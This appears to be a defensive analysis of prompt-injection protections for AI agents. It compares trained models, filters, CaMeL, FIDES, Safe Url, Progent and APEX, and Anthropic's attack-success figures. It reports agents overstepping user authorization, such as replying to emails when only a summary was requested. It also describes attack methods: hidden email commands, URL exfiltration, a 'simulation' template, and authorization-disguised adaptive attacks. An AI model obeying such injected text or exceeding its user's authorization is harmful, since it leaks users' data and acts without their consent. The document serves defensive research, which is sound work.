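Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's results also show that training against injected commands doesn't necessarily teach a model what its user has authorized. When the user asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B wrongly replied to about half the emails, and SecAlign's version of the model replied to 85% to 88%. In another test, both models correctly refused to act on 4,300 injections, but when told to flag suspicious content, SecAlign's version reported only 54.6% of them, compared with 89.8% for the original. These results cover one older model, and Claude's score of under 1% on the unrevised emails shows that other training can do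 much better.

### Does the argument count against filters too?

The proof applies to any model or filter that has to decide from the same information. A filter that reads only the email is in a worse position than the model, because many more legitimate and illegitimate cases look identical without the manager's request.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two versions of Meta's PromptGuard on pairs of emails that differed in one clause. One email said that company policy had already authorized the assistant to reply, and the other said that an automated reply would be fine. The filters scored between 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the two apart, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The test is slightly unfair to filters in general, because a developer could train one to recognize claims of authorization, but such a filter would also block true claims.

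The model can use information from outside the email. In another experiment, a user gave an agent a vaguely worded responsibility, and a colleague then asked for something outside it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied with 29.9% of these requests when it had not dealt with the colleague before. After a series of ordinary requests showed it what the job involved, the rate fell to 7.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell less, from 36.2% to 24.5%. The agents still carried out over 90% of legitimate requests. An attacker could exploit this by sending innocent requests first to change what the agent regards as normal.

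A clear instruction from the user helped as well. When one email combined an authorized request with an unauthorized request to write to an outsider, GPT-5.4 wrote to the outsider in 34% of cases. After the user added that external messages needed approval, it never did. GPT-5.2's rate fell from 65% to 12%.

### What an operator gets from a hardened model

This use of the whole conversation is the strongest reason to put a defense in the model. An operator could send the same conversation to a separate checker, but a good checker would need the same training. Only training improves the decision the assistant itself makes after reading the manager's request, her earlier corrections and all eleven emails.

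The model still depends on the software around it to label text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training teaches a model to trust text according to its label, so a program that labels a stranger's text as the user's gives that text the user's authority. Training the model to resist instructions in tool results would not help in that case.

Training also can't guarantee resistance. Argon, the most resistant model in the swarm study, failed in a third of the scenarios, and its developers conclude that defenses shouldn't rely on the model alone. Dziemian and colleagues reach the same conclusion because attacks transfer across models and scenarios. Attacks that beat Opus 4.5 worked on the other models in their contest 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, and one template, which told the agent it was in a simulation, worked in 21 of 41 scenarios. Someone who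 finds a weakness in a popular model may therefore be able to use it against every product built on that model, and against some built on other models.

Fixing a weakness by retraining the model is slow. If Sublime Security or Barracuda finds a new injection in the manager's mail, a filter can block that wording within minutes. Teaching the model to resist the underlying trick requires generating new examples, training on them, and checking that the model hasn't started to refuse ordinary work. OpenAI has been doing this from one model to the next, so an operator may have to wait for the next release.

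An operator also benefits only from training that someone has done. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash do well on general benchmarks, but each resisted the strongest swarm in only 1% of scenarios. A company that runs one of them on its own computers could apply SecAlign's method, which needs no human labeling, though it could hardly match the computing power behind GPT-Red. A company that rents its model can't train it this way and can only choose a more resistant one.

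## CaMeL and Safe Url: checks on what the agent does

Filters and training are both meant to stop an injection from fooling the agent. Action checks limit what the agent can do when an injection succeeds anyway. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is a particularly strict example. It lets a model read the finance manager's mail but prevents its text from changing which tools run. This works well when a program can lay out the task in advance, but badly when the next step depends on an email's contents.

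### CaMeL and the eleventh email

Suppose the manager again asks her assistant to answer the day's meeting requests, one of which hides an order to forward confidential mail. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe CaMeL's parts. Applied to her request, they would work like this:

1. A planning model receives only her request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
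2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program. It fetches the emails and stores them in variables that the planner can name but not read.
3. When the program needs a fact from an email, the interpreter passes the email to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools, and its answer has to fit a type that the program specifies, such as a time or a yes or no.
4. The interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags.
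5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the call, its settings and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

The program might look like this:

```
for email in get_emails("today"):
    if ask_reader("Is this a meeting request?", email, YesNo):
        time = ask_reader("What time does it propose?", email, Time)
        free = check_calendar(time)
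        send_email(email.sender, "That works." if free else "Sorry, I'm busy then.")
```

The hidden instruction may well fool the quarantined model, but that model can't search or forward anything, and the program has no line that does either. At worst, the eleventh email produces a wrong answer about whether it is a meeting request, or a wrong time.

The email policy still has to handle a recipient who is a stranger. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a policy that sends mail to trusted addresses automatically and asks the user about unknown ones. Under that policy, the manager would have to approve a reply to every new contact. Her company could write a looser policy that allows replies to the sender of a message if the mail server has authenticated the sender's address.

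Willison had proposed the split between two models in 2023, but without the tags, and DeepMind's researchers found a flaw in that version. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An injection in the notes can't change the plan, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, so the document goes to the attacker. In CaMeL, the tag shows that the address came from the notes, so the policy can block the email or require the user's approval first.

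### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL guarantees that an email can't add a tool call to the program, although the email's contents can affect which branch runs. If the tags and policies are correct, it also guarantees that tools receive only the values the policies allow. Neither guarantee depends on a model recognizing an attack, so a more persuasive email doesn't weaken them. CaMeL is the closest equivalent for agents so far to the parameterized queries that prevent SQL injection.

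Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) give CaMeL's published results on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated tasks, in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. Under attack, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. No injection of the kind CaMeL was built to stop succeeded.

The guarantee doesn't cover text. If the manager asks for a summary of her mail, an injection can make the quarantined model write a false one, and she may act on it. The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes this harm. The guarantee also assumes that her own request is trustworthy, which is false if somebody tricks her into pasting hostile text into it.

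Information can also leak through the program's choices. In the program above, a stranger who proposes Thursday at three learns whether the manager is free then, although the reply contains nothing from her calendar. She is happy to reveal that, but other programs could reveal things she would rather keep private. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two leaks of this general kind in their own system, one of which relied on the attacker triggering an error.

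CaMeL also checks its policies one call at a time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action permitted on its own can still complete a workflow the user forbade. Nikolaou and colleagues address part of this problem by checking the whole program before any of it runs. Their system can enforce a rule such as "never disconnect a computer from the network before a person has approved it", and if a program breaks the rule, it shows the planner an example of the violation. The system simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

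### FIDES labels data for trust and secrecy

Microsoft's FIDES keeps more of the ordinary agent loop. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", and combined data is trusted only if all its parts are. The secrecy label lists who may read the data, and combined data keeps only the readers that all its parts share. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read a budget, and Ben, Carla and Dan may read a memo, then a message that draws on both has these readers:

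{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dan} = {Ben, Carla}

A policy can then require a trusted label for any action with serious consequences, and can allow a message only if:

recipients ⊆ readers of the message

Simpler checks on tools and recipients can allow a reply to a stranger even when an injection has put confidential text in it. The second rule blocks that reply because of the label on the text.

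Adding these rules to an ordinary agent can block much of its legitimate work. The agent keeps everything it reads in one context, so after it reads one untrusted email, all its later tool calls count as untrusted too. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that every call to a label-checking email tool would then fail the tool's policy check.

FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted data in variables, as CaMeL does, but its planner can choose each step after looking at trusted results instead of writing the whole program first. Costa and colleagues give the example of a request to check three emails for a meeting invitation and, if there is one, add it to the calendar. The planner uses a quarantined model to check for an invitation and reads only its yes-or-no answer. If the answer is yes, the planner has the quarantined model copy the meeting's details into a variable, then passes the variable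 to the calendar tool without reading it.

Strictly speaking, the yes-or-no answer is still untrusted, so the designer has to relax the rule for answers this short. The risk is small because a single bit can't carry an instruction. An attacker could put a false meeting in the calendar, but anyone could do that by sending a plausible invitation.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and one fixed type of attack. The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack, and the number of attacks that succeeded after the team removed cases the benchmark scored incorrectly.

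| Agent | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 152 |
| Ordinary, with policies | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 0 |
| FIDES, no policies | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% | 21 |
| FIDES, with policies | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 0 |

The policies stopped every attack on either agent, so the benefit of FIDES's variables is that the agent can complete more tasks under the policies. Travel is the exception, because the policies let many travel tools run even after the agent has read untrusted data. A better model also helps. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. But in many of the banking failures, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. A better model wouldn't fix those failures, because the policy is supposed to block such actions.

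### Simpler designs for narrower jobs

CaMeL is the most elaborate of six designs that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues collected in 2025. All six restrict an agent so that untrusted text can't trigger an action with serious consequences. In the simplest, a customer service chatbot picks from a fixed list of actions, such as fetching a link to the customer's last order, and never reads their results.

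Another design gives each document to a separate model with no tools. If the finance manager wants this month's invoices sent to the accounting department, each model reads one file and checks whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can be wrongly counted as an invoice, which an attacker could also achieve by sending a fake invoice, but it can't affect how the system treats the other files.

Such designs suit products that do one job. A company could build an invoice collector this way without writing policies for every tool a general assistant might use.

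### Safe Url watches one exit

OpenAI analyzes attacks in terms of sources and sinks. A source is a way to influence the agent, such as a web page it reads. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending data to a third party. An attacker needs both, so a defender who can't make the source safe can still guard the sink. OpenAI's Safe Url does this without restricting the agent's plan.

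Opening a web address is a less obvious sink than sending an email. If an injection makes the agent load an image from an address that ends in the manager's account number, the website's log records the number. The manager may not notice, because agents often load images in the background.

Safe Url compares the complete address the agent wants to open with an index of public pages, which OpenAI's crawler builds without access to anyone's conversations. An address already in the index is unlikely to contain the manager's private data, so the agent can open it automatically. For other addresses, the system either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the step and tells the agent to try another way. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a list of trusted websites wouldn't solve the problem, because many reputable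 sites redirect visitors elsewhere and a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

Like CaMeL's tags, this check depends on where the address came from, not on whether it looks suspicious. It is much easier to add to an existing product than CaMeL, but it protects against much less. It would not stop the assistant from forwarding confidential mail, and it doesn't make a page's content trustworthy.

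An agent can also leak a little information through its choice among pages that are already public. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on a security researcher's blog, points this out, and OpenAI's paper on the method acknowledges it. A check on actions protects only the places where developers have installed it. The researcher reported the original leak to OpenAI in early 2023, and OpenAI added a first version of the check that December, but the researcher found ways around it and found that the macOS and iOS apps lacked it.

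OpenAI says that its safety training already defeats most of the attacks it knows of, and that Safe Url handles the rest. Its two posts give no success rate for Safe Url, so it is hard to say how much the check adds.

### An adaptive attack on Progent

The adaptive attacks that broke twelve defenses in 2025 were not tried on designs that commit to a plan before reading untrusted text. Narisetty and colleagues warn that confidence in action checks comes mostly from tests against fixed lists of attacks, which had also made filters and trained models look strong. In June 2026 they reported a small adaptive test of Progent, which checks each tool call against rules that specify the permitted tools and settings. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and can update them during the task.

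That model is the obvious weak point, so the adaptive attack targeted it. The injected text presented the malicious action as a harmless step that somebody had already authorized, to try to get the model to add the action to the rules. The agent and the rule writer both ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. Each figure is an average of three runs on eight user tasks per application, with every task paired with every attack goal.

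| Simulated application | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, Progent | Adaptive attack success, Progent | Tasks completed under attack, no defense | Tasks completed under attack, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office tasks | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

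The adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one on average, which suggests that it was weak. Narisetty and colleagues think the polite disguise also made the agent less likely to obey. They tried a single handwritten template, whereas the search that beat the filters used failed attempts to keep improving its attacks. The result is encouraging but is little evidence of how Progent would perform against a search like that, or against an attack that uses only permitted tools.

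The defense's drawbacks are clearer. Progent made about 15 times as many calls to the language model per task, and the agent finished far fewer office and Slack tasks.

### AgentDyn: tasks that change along the way

A plan written in advance is easiest to follow when nothing unexpected happens. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. They built 60 tasks that all require such a change, in shopping, software projects and daily life, and paired them with attacks to make 560 test cases. Each task also includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party. For example, a checkout page might tell the agent to log in first, and the agent then has to fetch a passcode from the user's email.

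An undefended agent running GPT-4o completed 53% of these tasks when it was not under attack, and 38% of the attacks on it succeeded. With CaMeL, the agent completed none of the tasks and no attacks succeeded, and the results were the same for the three other models in the main comparison. Progent completed 7% of the tasks and let through 2% of the attacks. DRIFT, which also makes an initial plan but can approve departures from it, completed 30% of the tasks and let through 1% of the attacks.

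CaMeL's score of zero shows that it can't do this kind of task, but not how often a user would need it to. Li and colleagues chose only tasks that a fixed program can't complete. They also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, although a real assistant could, because agents that stopped to ask would have failed the task.

Estimates of how common such tasks are depend on the definition. Costa and colleagues found that 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 44% of its banking tasks need a sequence of tool calls that depends on the data the agent finds. Overall, that is a far larger share than the other count of 6 in 97. The two counts probably differ because a program with branches can handle some unexpected data. An operator considering CaMeL would have to count such tasks among its own users' requests.

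Meta SecAlign, a trained model, had the best balance of usefulness and security in Li and colleagues' tests. It completed 55% of the tasks, and 9% of the attacks on it succeeded. But the tests used one fixed attack template, and the same model had already failed against an adaptive search, so the benchmark is much better evidence about usefulness than about security.

### APEX: a contract in place of a program

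*APEX* (2026) describes a check that limits what the agent may do without fixing the order of its steps. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, APEX turns the user's request into a contract. For the finance manager, the contract might allow replies to today's meeting requests, provided each recipient comes from the sender field of one of those emails. The agent then chooses its own steps. When it tries to send something, APEX traces each setting of the tool call back through a record of earlier tool results, and rejects the call if the contract doesn't account for it.

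APEX also plants decoys by replacing pieces of untrusted text that the task doesn't need with random tokens that an attacker can't predict. If a token turns up in a recipient's address, the agent must have used text it didn't need, and APEX blocks the message.

In tests of APEX with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no attack succeeded on five of six benchmarks, and 0.56% of attacks succeeded on the sixth. On AgentDojo, the agent completed 87% of its ordinary tasks with APEX and 89% without a defense. APEX also stopped every attack in three tests with adaptive attacks.

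The same researchers reran CaMeL and got worse results than its designers had reported. It let through 1.1% of attacks on AgentDojo and 13.8% on a second benchmark, which gives the agent extra tools that serve the attacker. An adaptive attack raised its failure rate on part of the second benchmark from 10.8% to 26.3%. These failures could have happened without an email rewriting a program. A missing policy could explain them, and so could the scoring, since Costa and colleagues found that AgentDojo sometimes counts an attack as successful after a policy has blocked it.

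APEX's zeros should also be read with caution, because its designers ran the tests and the results exclude attacks that stay within what the user authorized. In the designers' example, a user asks for a reply to an email thread, and the attacker influences only what the reply says. This situation is common for email assistants.

### When the email has to decide the next step

The APEX paper acknowledges that a contract can't fully express a request such as "execute the TODOs in this email". The user has let whoever wrote the email decide what the agent should do, so there are no definite actions to specify in advance. Narisetty and colleagues call such tasks the deepest open problem for action checks.

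The finance manager's request is a milder case. A designer can prepare a short list of allowed responses to each email, such as accepting, declining or proposing another time, and let the quarantined model choose from it. An attacker can then cause a wrong choice but can't add a new response. However, if a stranger writes "please suggest two times and copy in my secretary", the list has no response that includes the secretary. The assistant can leave her out, ask the manager, or let a model with access to tools read the email and decide. Letting that model decide is the most useful choice, but an attacker's email could then cause actions that aren't on the list.

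Agents that operate a computer through its screen face this problem constantly, because they can't tell which buttons exist until they look. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a planner that writes its entire program before it sees the screen, including branches for what it might find. Making this useful took as much engineering as building a complete computer-use agent. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) notes that planning without seeing the screen limits what such an agent can do. A newer method shows the planner a screenshot with the untrusted parts masked, but it relies on website owners to mark those parts.

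### How close this comes to a checksum

CaMeL's program and APEX's contract set a standard in advance, as the checksum does in the file transfer. The software fixes them before the agent reads anything a stranger wrote, so no email can alter them. The check also happens where the action takes effect. For tasks that someone can specify in advance, this is the closest thing agents have to the 1984 end-to-end check.

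A program or contract only partly resembles a checksum. A checksum covers every byte of a file, while a program or contract covers which actions are allowed and where data may go, not whether a reply is true or sensible. Somebody also has to use judgment to write a policy, whereas a computer can calculate a checksum without any.

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, point out that CaMeL and FIDES apply the same policies to every user of a product. In their example, a rule lets the agent send passport details only to recognized airlines. This would block a customer who books through a specialist travel service, and it would still let the agent share the details of a customer who never wants them shared. They reviewed 21 proposals that let users influence the policy. None fully combined low user effort, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend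 on a model's judgment.

Having a model write the rules saves the user work but creates other errors. In AgentDyn, Progent's rule writer handled large sets of tools poorly, and its mistakes built up over a long task until it had blocked almost every useful tool. The labels can also be wrong. Narisetty and colleagues report that in the deployed form of FIDES, data counts as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

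### Approvals that nobody reads

Most of these designs ask the user when the policy can't settle a case. When Willison proposed the two-model design, he predicted that asking the user would fail, because people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible.

Anthropic has since tested this in its programming agent, Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or rejected the agent's commands. Partway through, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. About 17% rejected it when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

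The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than the finance manager would. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that asks for fewer approvals. Even so, the study directly measured how often people catch a dangerous action, and the drop over a session is what fatigue would produce. Anthropic's report that users approve 97% of permission requests is weaker evidence, because most requests are probably harmless.

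Other research suggests why people stop reading approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request gave the user too little information, such as a script's name but not what the script would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than growing trust, so products that learn from past approvals could wrongly treat them as a sign of trust.

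Anthropic responded by having a classifier review the agent's actions. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study, far more than the testers did. But a classifier can fail in ways that CaMeL's fixed policies can't, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

These results make it very important whether a policy blocks an action or asks the user to approve it. A policy that blocks mail to unknown addresses stops the attack on the finance manager. If the policy asks her instead, and she is no more careful than the testers, she will approve about six in seven malicious messages. An operator should therefore block what it can and save questions for rare, irreversible actions such as a first payment to a new supplier.

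It may also help to ask for approval of the whole task at once. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, but they show that people read the plans. CaMeL already produces a plan before it opens any email, so an assistant could show the manager that plan in plain English and ask for her approval only once.

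## Anthropic's browser agents measured with and without outer safeguards

The classifier that reviews Claude Code's commands is one of several defenses Anthropic puts around its Claude models. Since November 2025, the company has published results of attacks on the same models with and without these outer defenses. These are the closest so far to a controlled comparison between a trained model on its own and the same model behind a filter. In most of the browser tests, the outer defenses stopped the great majority of the attacks that beat the model. They helped much less in tests of agents that operate a computer's screen, where the attacker could try 200 times.

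### Training, classifiers and red-teamers

In November 2025 Anthropic described three kinds of work against prompt injection, using an example much like the attack on the finance manager.

Anthropic trains Claude by reinforcement learning on simulated web pages containing injections. The model earns a reward for recognizing an injection and refusing to comply, even if the text sounds urgent or official. Anthropic also runs classifiers over all untrusted content that enters the model's context to detect commands in hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons. When the classifiers detect one, they change the model's behavior. Human researchers also red-team the agent, attacking it to find its weaknesses. Red-teaming blocks nothing by itself, but Anthropic says people consistently find more creative attacks than automated systems do.

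The classifiers are less separate from the model than the word "filter" suggests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the developer's report on its tests of the new model, they mainly alert the model to a suspected injection, and the model takes the warning into account. With Opus 4.8, Anthropic described the classifiers as probes trained on "internal model representations", the numbers a model computes as it processes text. A probe can therefore use some of the model's own understanding of a page. But building one requires access to the model's internals, so an email security vendor couldn't add a probe to somebody else's model.

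Some products also have auto mode, which filters inputs with the probes and checks actions with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

### The browser results

Anthropic's first published figures with safeguards on and off were for its Chrome extension. An automated attacker combined techniques that had worked before and had 100 tries in each simulated web environment. For each model, the table gives the share of encountered injections that succeeded.

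| Model | Model alone | Old safeguards | New safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The old safeguards barely helped Opus 4.5, so a second layer can add very little to a trained model. The new ones cut every model's attack success rate by at least four-fifths. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5, they included a better system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and a better classifier, so the table doesn't show the classifier's effect alone. Anthropic used another model, Haiku 4.5, to identify successful attacks. It found that Haiku sometimes counted a failed attack as a success but almost never missed a real one, so the true rates may be a little lower.

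Anthropic has replaced this test twice as its models improved. In the later versions, the attacker had ten tries per scenario, and a program checked whether each attack worked.

| Test | Model | Successful tries, safeguards off | Successful tries, safeguards on | Scenarios broken, off | Scenarios broken, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026: 389 scenarios, automated attacker | Sonnet 4.5 | 16.23% | 0.46% | 49.4% | 2.1% |
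| | Opus 4.5 | 5.06% | 0.40% | 16.2% | 1.5% |
| | Opus 4.6 | 0.49% | 0.08% | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| Opus 4.8 card: 129 scenarios, attacks by professional red-teamers | Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% | 23.6% | 76.0% | 46.5% |
| | Opus 4.7 | 40.0% | 4.2% | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 62.8% | 3.9% |
| | Mythos Preview | 5.9% | 2.4% | 14.0% | 6.2% |
| July 2026: 129 scenarios, auto mode as the safeguard | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 62.8% | 0.8% |
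| | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% | 55.0% | 0% |
| | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 8.5% | 0% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% | 7.0% | 0% |

The February figures are for models that act without writing out reasoning first, and the others are for models that reason first. The July figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.

Failure rates can be compared fairly within one test, but often not between tests. Opus 4.8 failed on 31.5% of tries and Opus 4.6 on 0.49%, but Opus 4.8 faced harder attacks, written by people Anthropic hired after the model reached near-zero rates on the older automated test. Opus 4.5's rate is 8.0% in one table and 5.06% in the other because it faced different attackers. Opus 4.8's two rates with safeguards, 0.5% and 0.08%, are for different safeguards.

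The last two tests seem to use the same attacks, since Opus 4.8 has identical results in both with the safeguards off. If so, the models' own resistance varied a lot between releases. Attacks succeeded on 5.9% of tries against Mythos Preview and 29.7% against its successor, Mythos 5. A company that upgraded and relied on training alone would have become about five times as vulnerable in a browser. With auto mode on, no attack on Mythos 5 succeeded.

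Auto mode's best result in this test was with the weaker models. About 400 of the 1,290 attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 on its own, and one succeeded with auto mode on. Opus 4.8 with auto mode also did better than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 without it, so for these attacks, adding the outer layer helped more than moving to a better-trained model.

### How many attacks beat both layers

Dividing the attack success rate with safeguards by the rate without them gives an estimate of the share of attacks that beat the model and also get past the safeguards. In the November test, the old safeguards let through 78% (10.7 ÷ 13.8) of the attacks that beat Sonnet 4, and the new ones let through 14%. For Opus 4.5, the old safeguards let through 95% and the new ones 18%.

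The division assumes that the attacks were equally strong in both conditions, and that no attack succeeded only because the safeguards were on. Results for individual attacks would give the share directly, but Anthropic doesn't publish them.

It is tempting to measure how often each layer fails and multiply the two rates. An example shows what can go wrong. Suppose 1,000 injections reach an agent, of which 900 are crude orders to ignore previous instructions and 100 are plausible business notes. The model resists all the crude ones and falls for 40 of the notes, so its failure rate is 4%. The filter catches all the crude ones and misses 60 of the notes, so its failure rate is 6%. Multiplying gives:

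0.04 × 0.06 = 0.0024, or 2.4 successful attacks

But all the failures are among the 100 notes. Even if the two layers fail independently on those, the number that beat both is:

100 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 24

The true rate is ten times what the multiplication predicted. The correct formula is:

P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(safeguards fail | model fails)

The second factor describes how well the safeguards catch the attacks that fool the model, which may be much harder to catch than the average attack. There is good reason to expect this, because in the adaptive attacks on stand-alone detectors, texts that read like ordinary office messages fooled both detectors and trained models.

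Anthropic's February results fit the same pattern. The safeguards let through 2.8% of the attacks that beat Sonnet 4.5. If that share were a fixed property of the safeguards, multiplying it by Opus 4.5's own failure rate would predict:

0.028 × 5.06% = 0.14%

Anthropic measured 0.40%, nearly three times the predicted rate. For Opus 4.6, the predicted rate is 0.014% and the measured rate was 0.08%, though the measured rate reflects only about three successful attempts. As the models got better, the attacks that still beat them seem to have been harder for the safeguards to stop too.

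The pattern is less consistent for the red-teamers' attacks. The safeguards let through 1.6% of the attacks that beat Opus 4.8, 10% for Opus 4.7, 41% for Mythos Preview and 47% for Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 was the weakest of the four models and Mythos Preview the strongest, so the difficulty of the attacks can't fully explain the differences. Perhaps the probes work better on some models' internals than on others, or some models respond better to a warning. A safeguard's results with one model don't reliably predict its results with another.

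The July table can't show whether auto mode's two layers "fail independently", as Anthropic says they do, because it gives browser results only with everything off and everything on. Testing for independence would require results with only the probes on and with only the classifier on. Anthropic's reason is that the probes inspect incoming data and the classifier inspects outgoing actions, but a convincing email could get past the probes and also make a harmful action look authorized to the classifier. The classifier isn't close to perfect on its own either, since it missed 11% of the planted dangerous commands in Anthropic's study of coding approvals.

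### Code and computer screens

Anthropic also tests agents that write code and agents that operate a computer by viewing the screen and clicking. The attacks come from Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and human ideas, and makes up to 200 attempts at each scenario. The safeguards in these tests are the probes, without the action classifier. The figures are for models that reason before responding.

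| Task | Model | Successful tries, probes off | Successful tries, probes on | Scenarios broken, off | Scenarios broken, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Coding | Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 8 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Computer screen | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Computer screen | Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 0.46% | 4 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
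| Computer screen | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |

Training reduced successful attacks on coding tasks more than the probes did. Without safeguards, moving from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 cut the attack success rate from 7.03% to 0.56%, while adding probes to Opus 4.8 cut it only to 2.09%. In the browser, safeguards helped more than training. Auto mode's action classifier can't be the only reason, because the safeguards reported with Opus 4.8 also worked far better in the browser than on coding tasks. The attacks may matter as much as the task, since people wrote ten for each browser scenario, while Shade made 200 tries.

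In the computer-screen tests, the probes reduced the number of successful attempts but did not reliably protect more scenarios. For Opus 4.8, the number of broken scenarios rose from seven to eight. Anthropic traces the increase to one scenario where no attempt succeeded with safeguards off and one in 200 succeeded with them on. That difference is surely chance, but a layer that greatly reduced the risk from a persistent attacker would have lowered the total.

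### Two hundred tries

The earlier formula for the chance of at least one success in k tries, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, assumes that each try succeeds independently with the same probability p. This assumption can be checked because Anthropic reports both the share of tries that succeed and the share of scenarios in which at least one try succeeds.

Opus 4.6 operated a computer screen against an earlier version of this test. With safeguards off, 17.8% of tries succeeded. After 200 tries the formula gives:

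1 − 0.822²⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 10⁻¹⁷

That is practically a certainty, but the attacker broke only 78.6% of scenarios. With safeguards on, 9.7% of attempts succeeded. The formula again predicts near certainty, but the attacker broke 57.1% of scenarios. Other results are also lower than the formula predicts.

| Test | Success per try | Tries | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, computer screen, safeguards off | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
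| Opus 4.6, computer screen, safeguards on | 9.7% | 200 | over 99.9% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, browser, safeguards off | 31.5% | 10 | 98% | 62.8% |
| Opus 5, browser, safeguards off | 3.70% | 10 | 31% | 8.5% |
| Opus 5, coding, probes on | 0.18% | 200 | 30% | 10% |

The formula fails because p is an average over scenarios that differ greatly. The 78.6% is 11 of 14 scenarios. If each try had a 22.7% chance of success in each of those 11 scenarios and no chance in the other three, the average would be 17.8%, and no number of tries would break more than 11. In the swarm study, where the attackers kept learning, later tries worked better than the formula predicted. Both effects can occur at once, but here the differences between scenarios have the larger effect.

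The finance manager can therefore learn little about her own assistant from an average rate. Her inbox and tools might resemble a scenario in which attacks never succeed, or one in which an attacker needs only a few tries. The safeguards lowered the average rate for Opus 4.6 by almost half, but an attacker who could keep trying still succeeded in eight scenarios, down from eleven.

Anthropic points out that the tests favor the attacker. Shade refines its attacks on the test scenarios themselves, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent and risks discovery with every failed attempt. The difference is smaller for a popular browser extension, which attackers can install and practice on.

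### What zero in 129 scenarios means

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* took its headline from the zero in the July results. Some of the doubt about that zero is simple statistics. If auto mode failed in 2.3% of such scenarios, the chance of seeing no failures in 129 would be:

0.977¹²⁹ ≈ 5%

A true failure rate of around 2% is therefore still compatible with the result.

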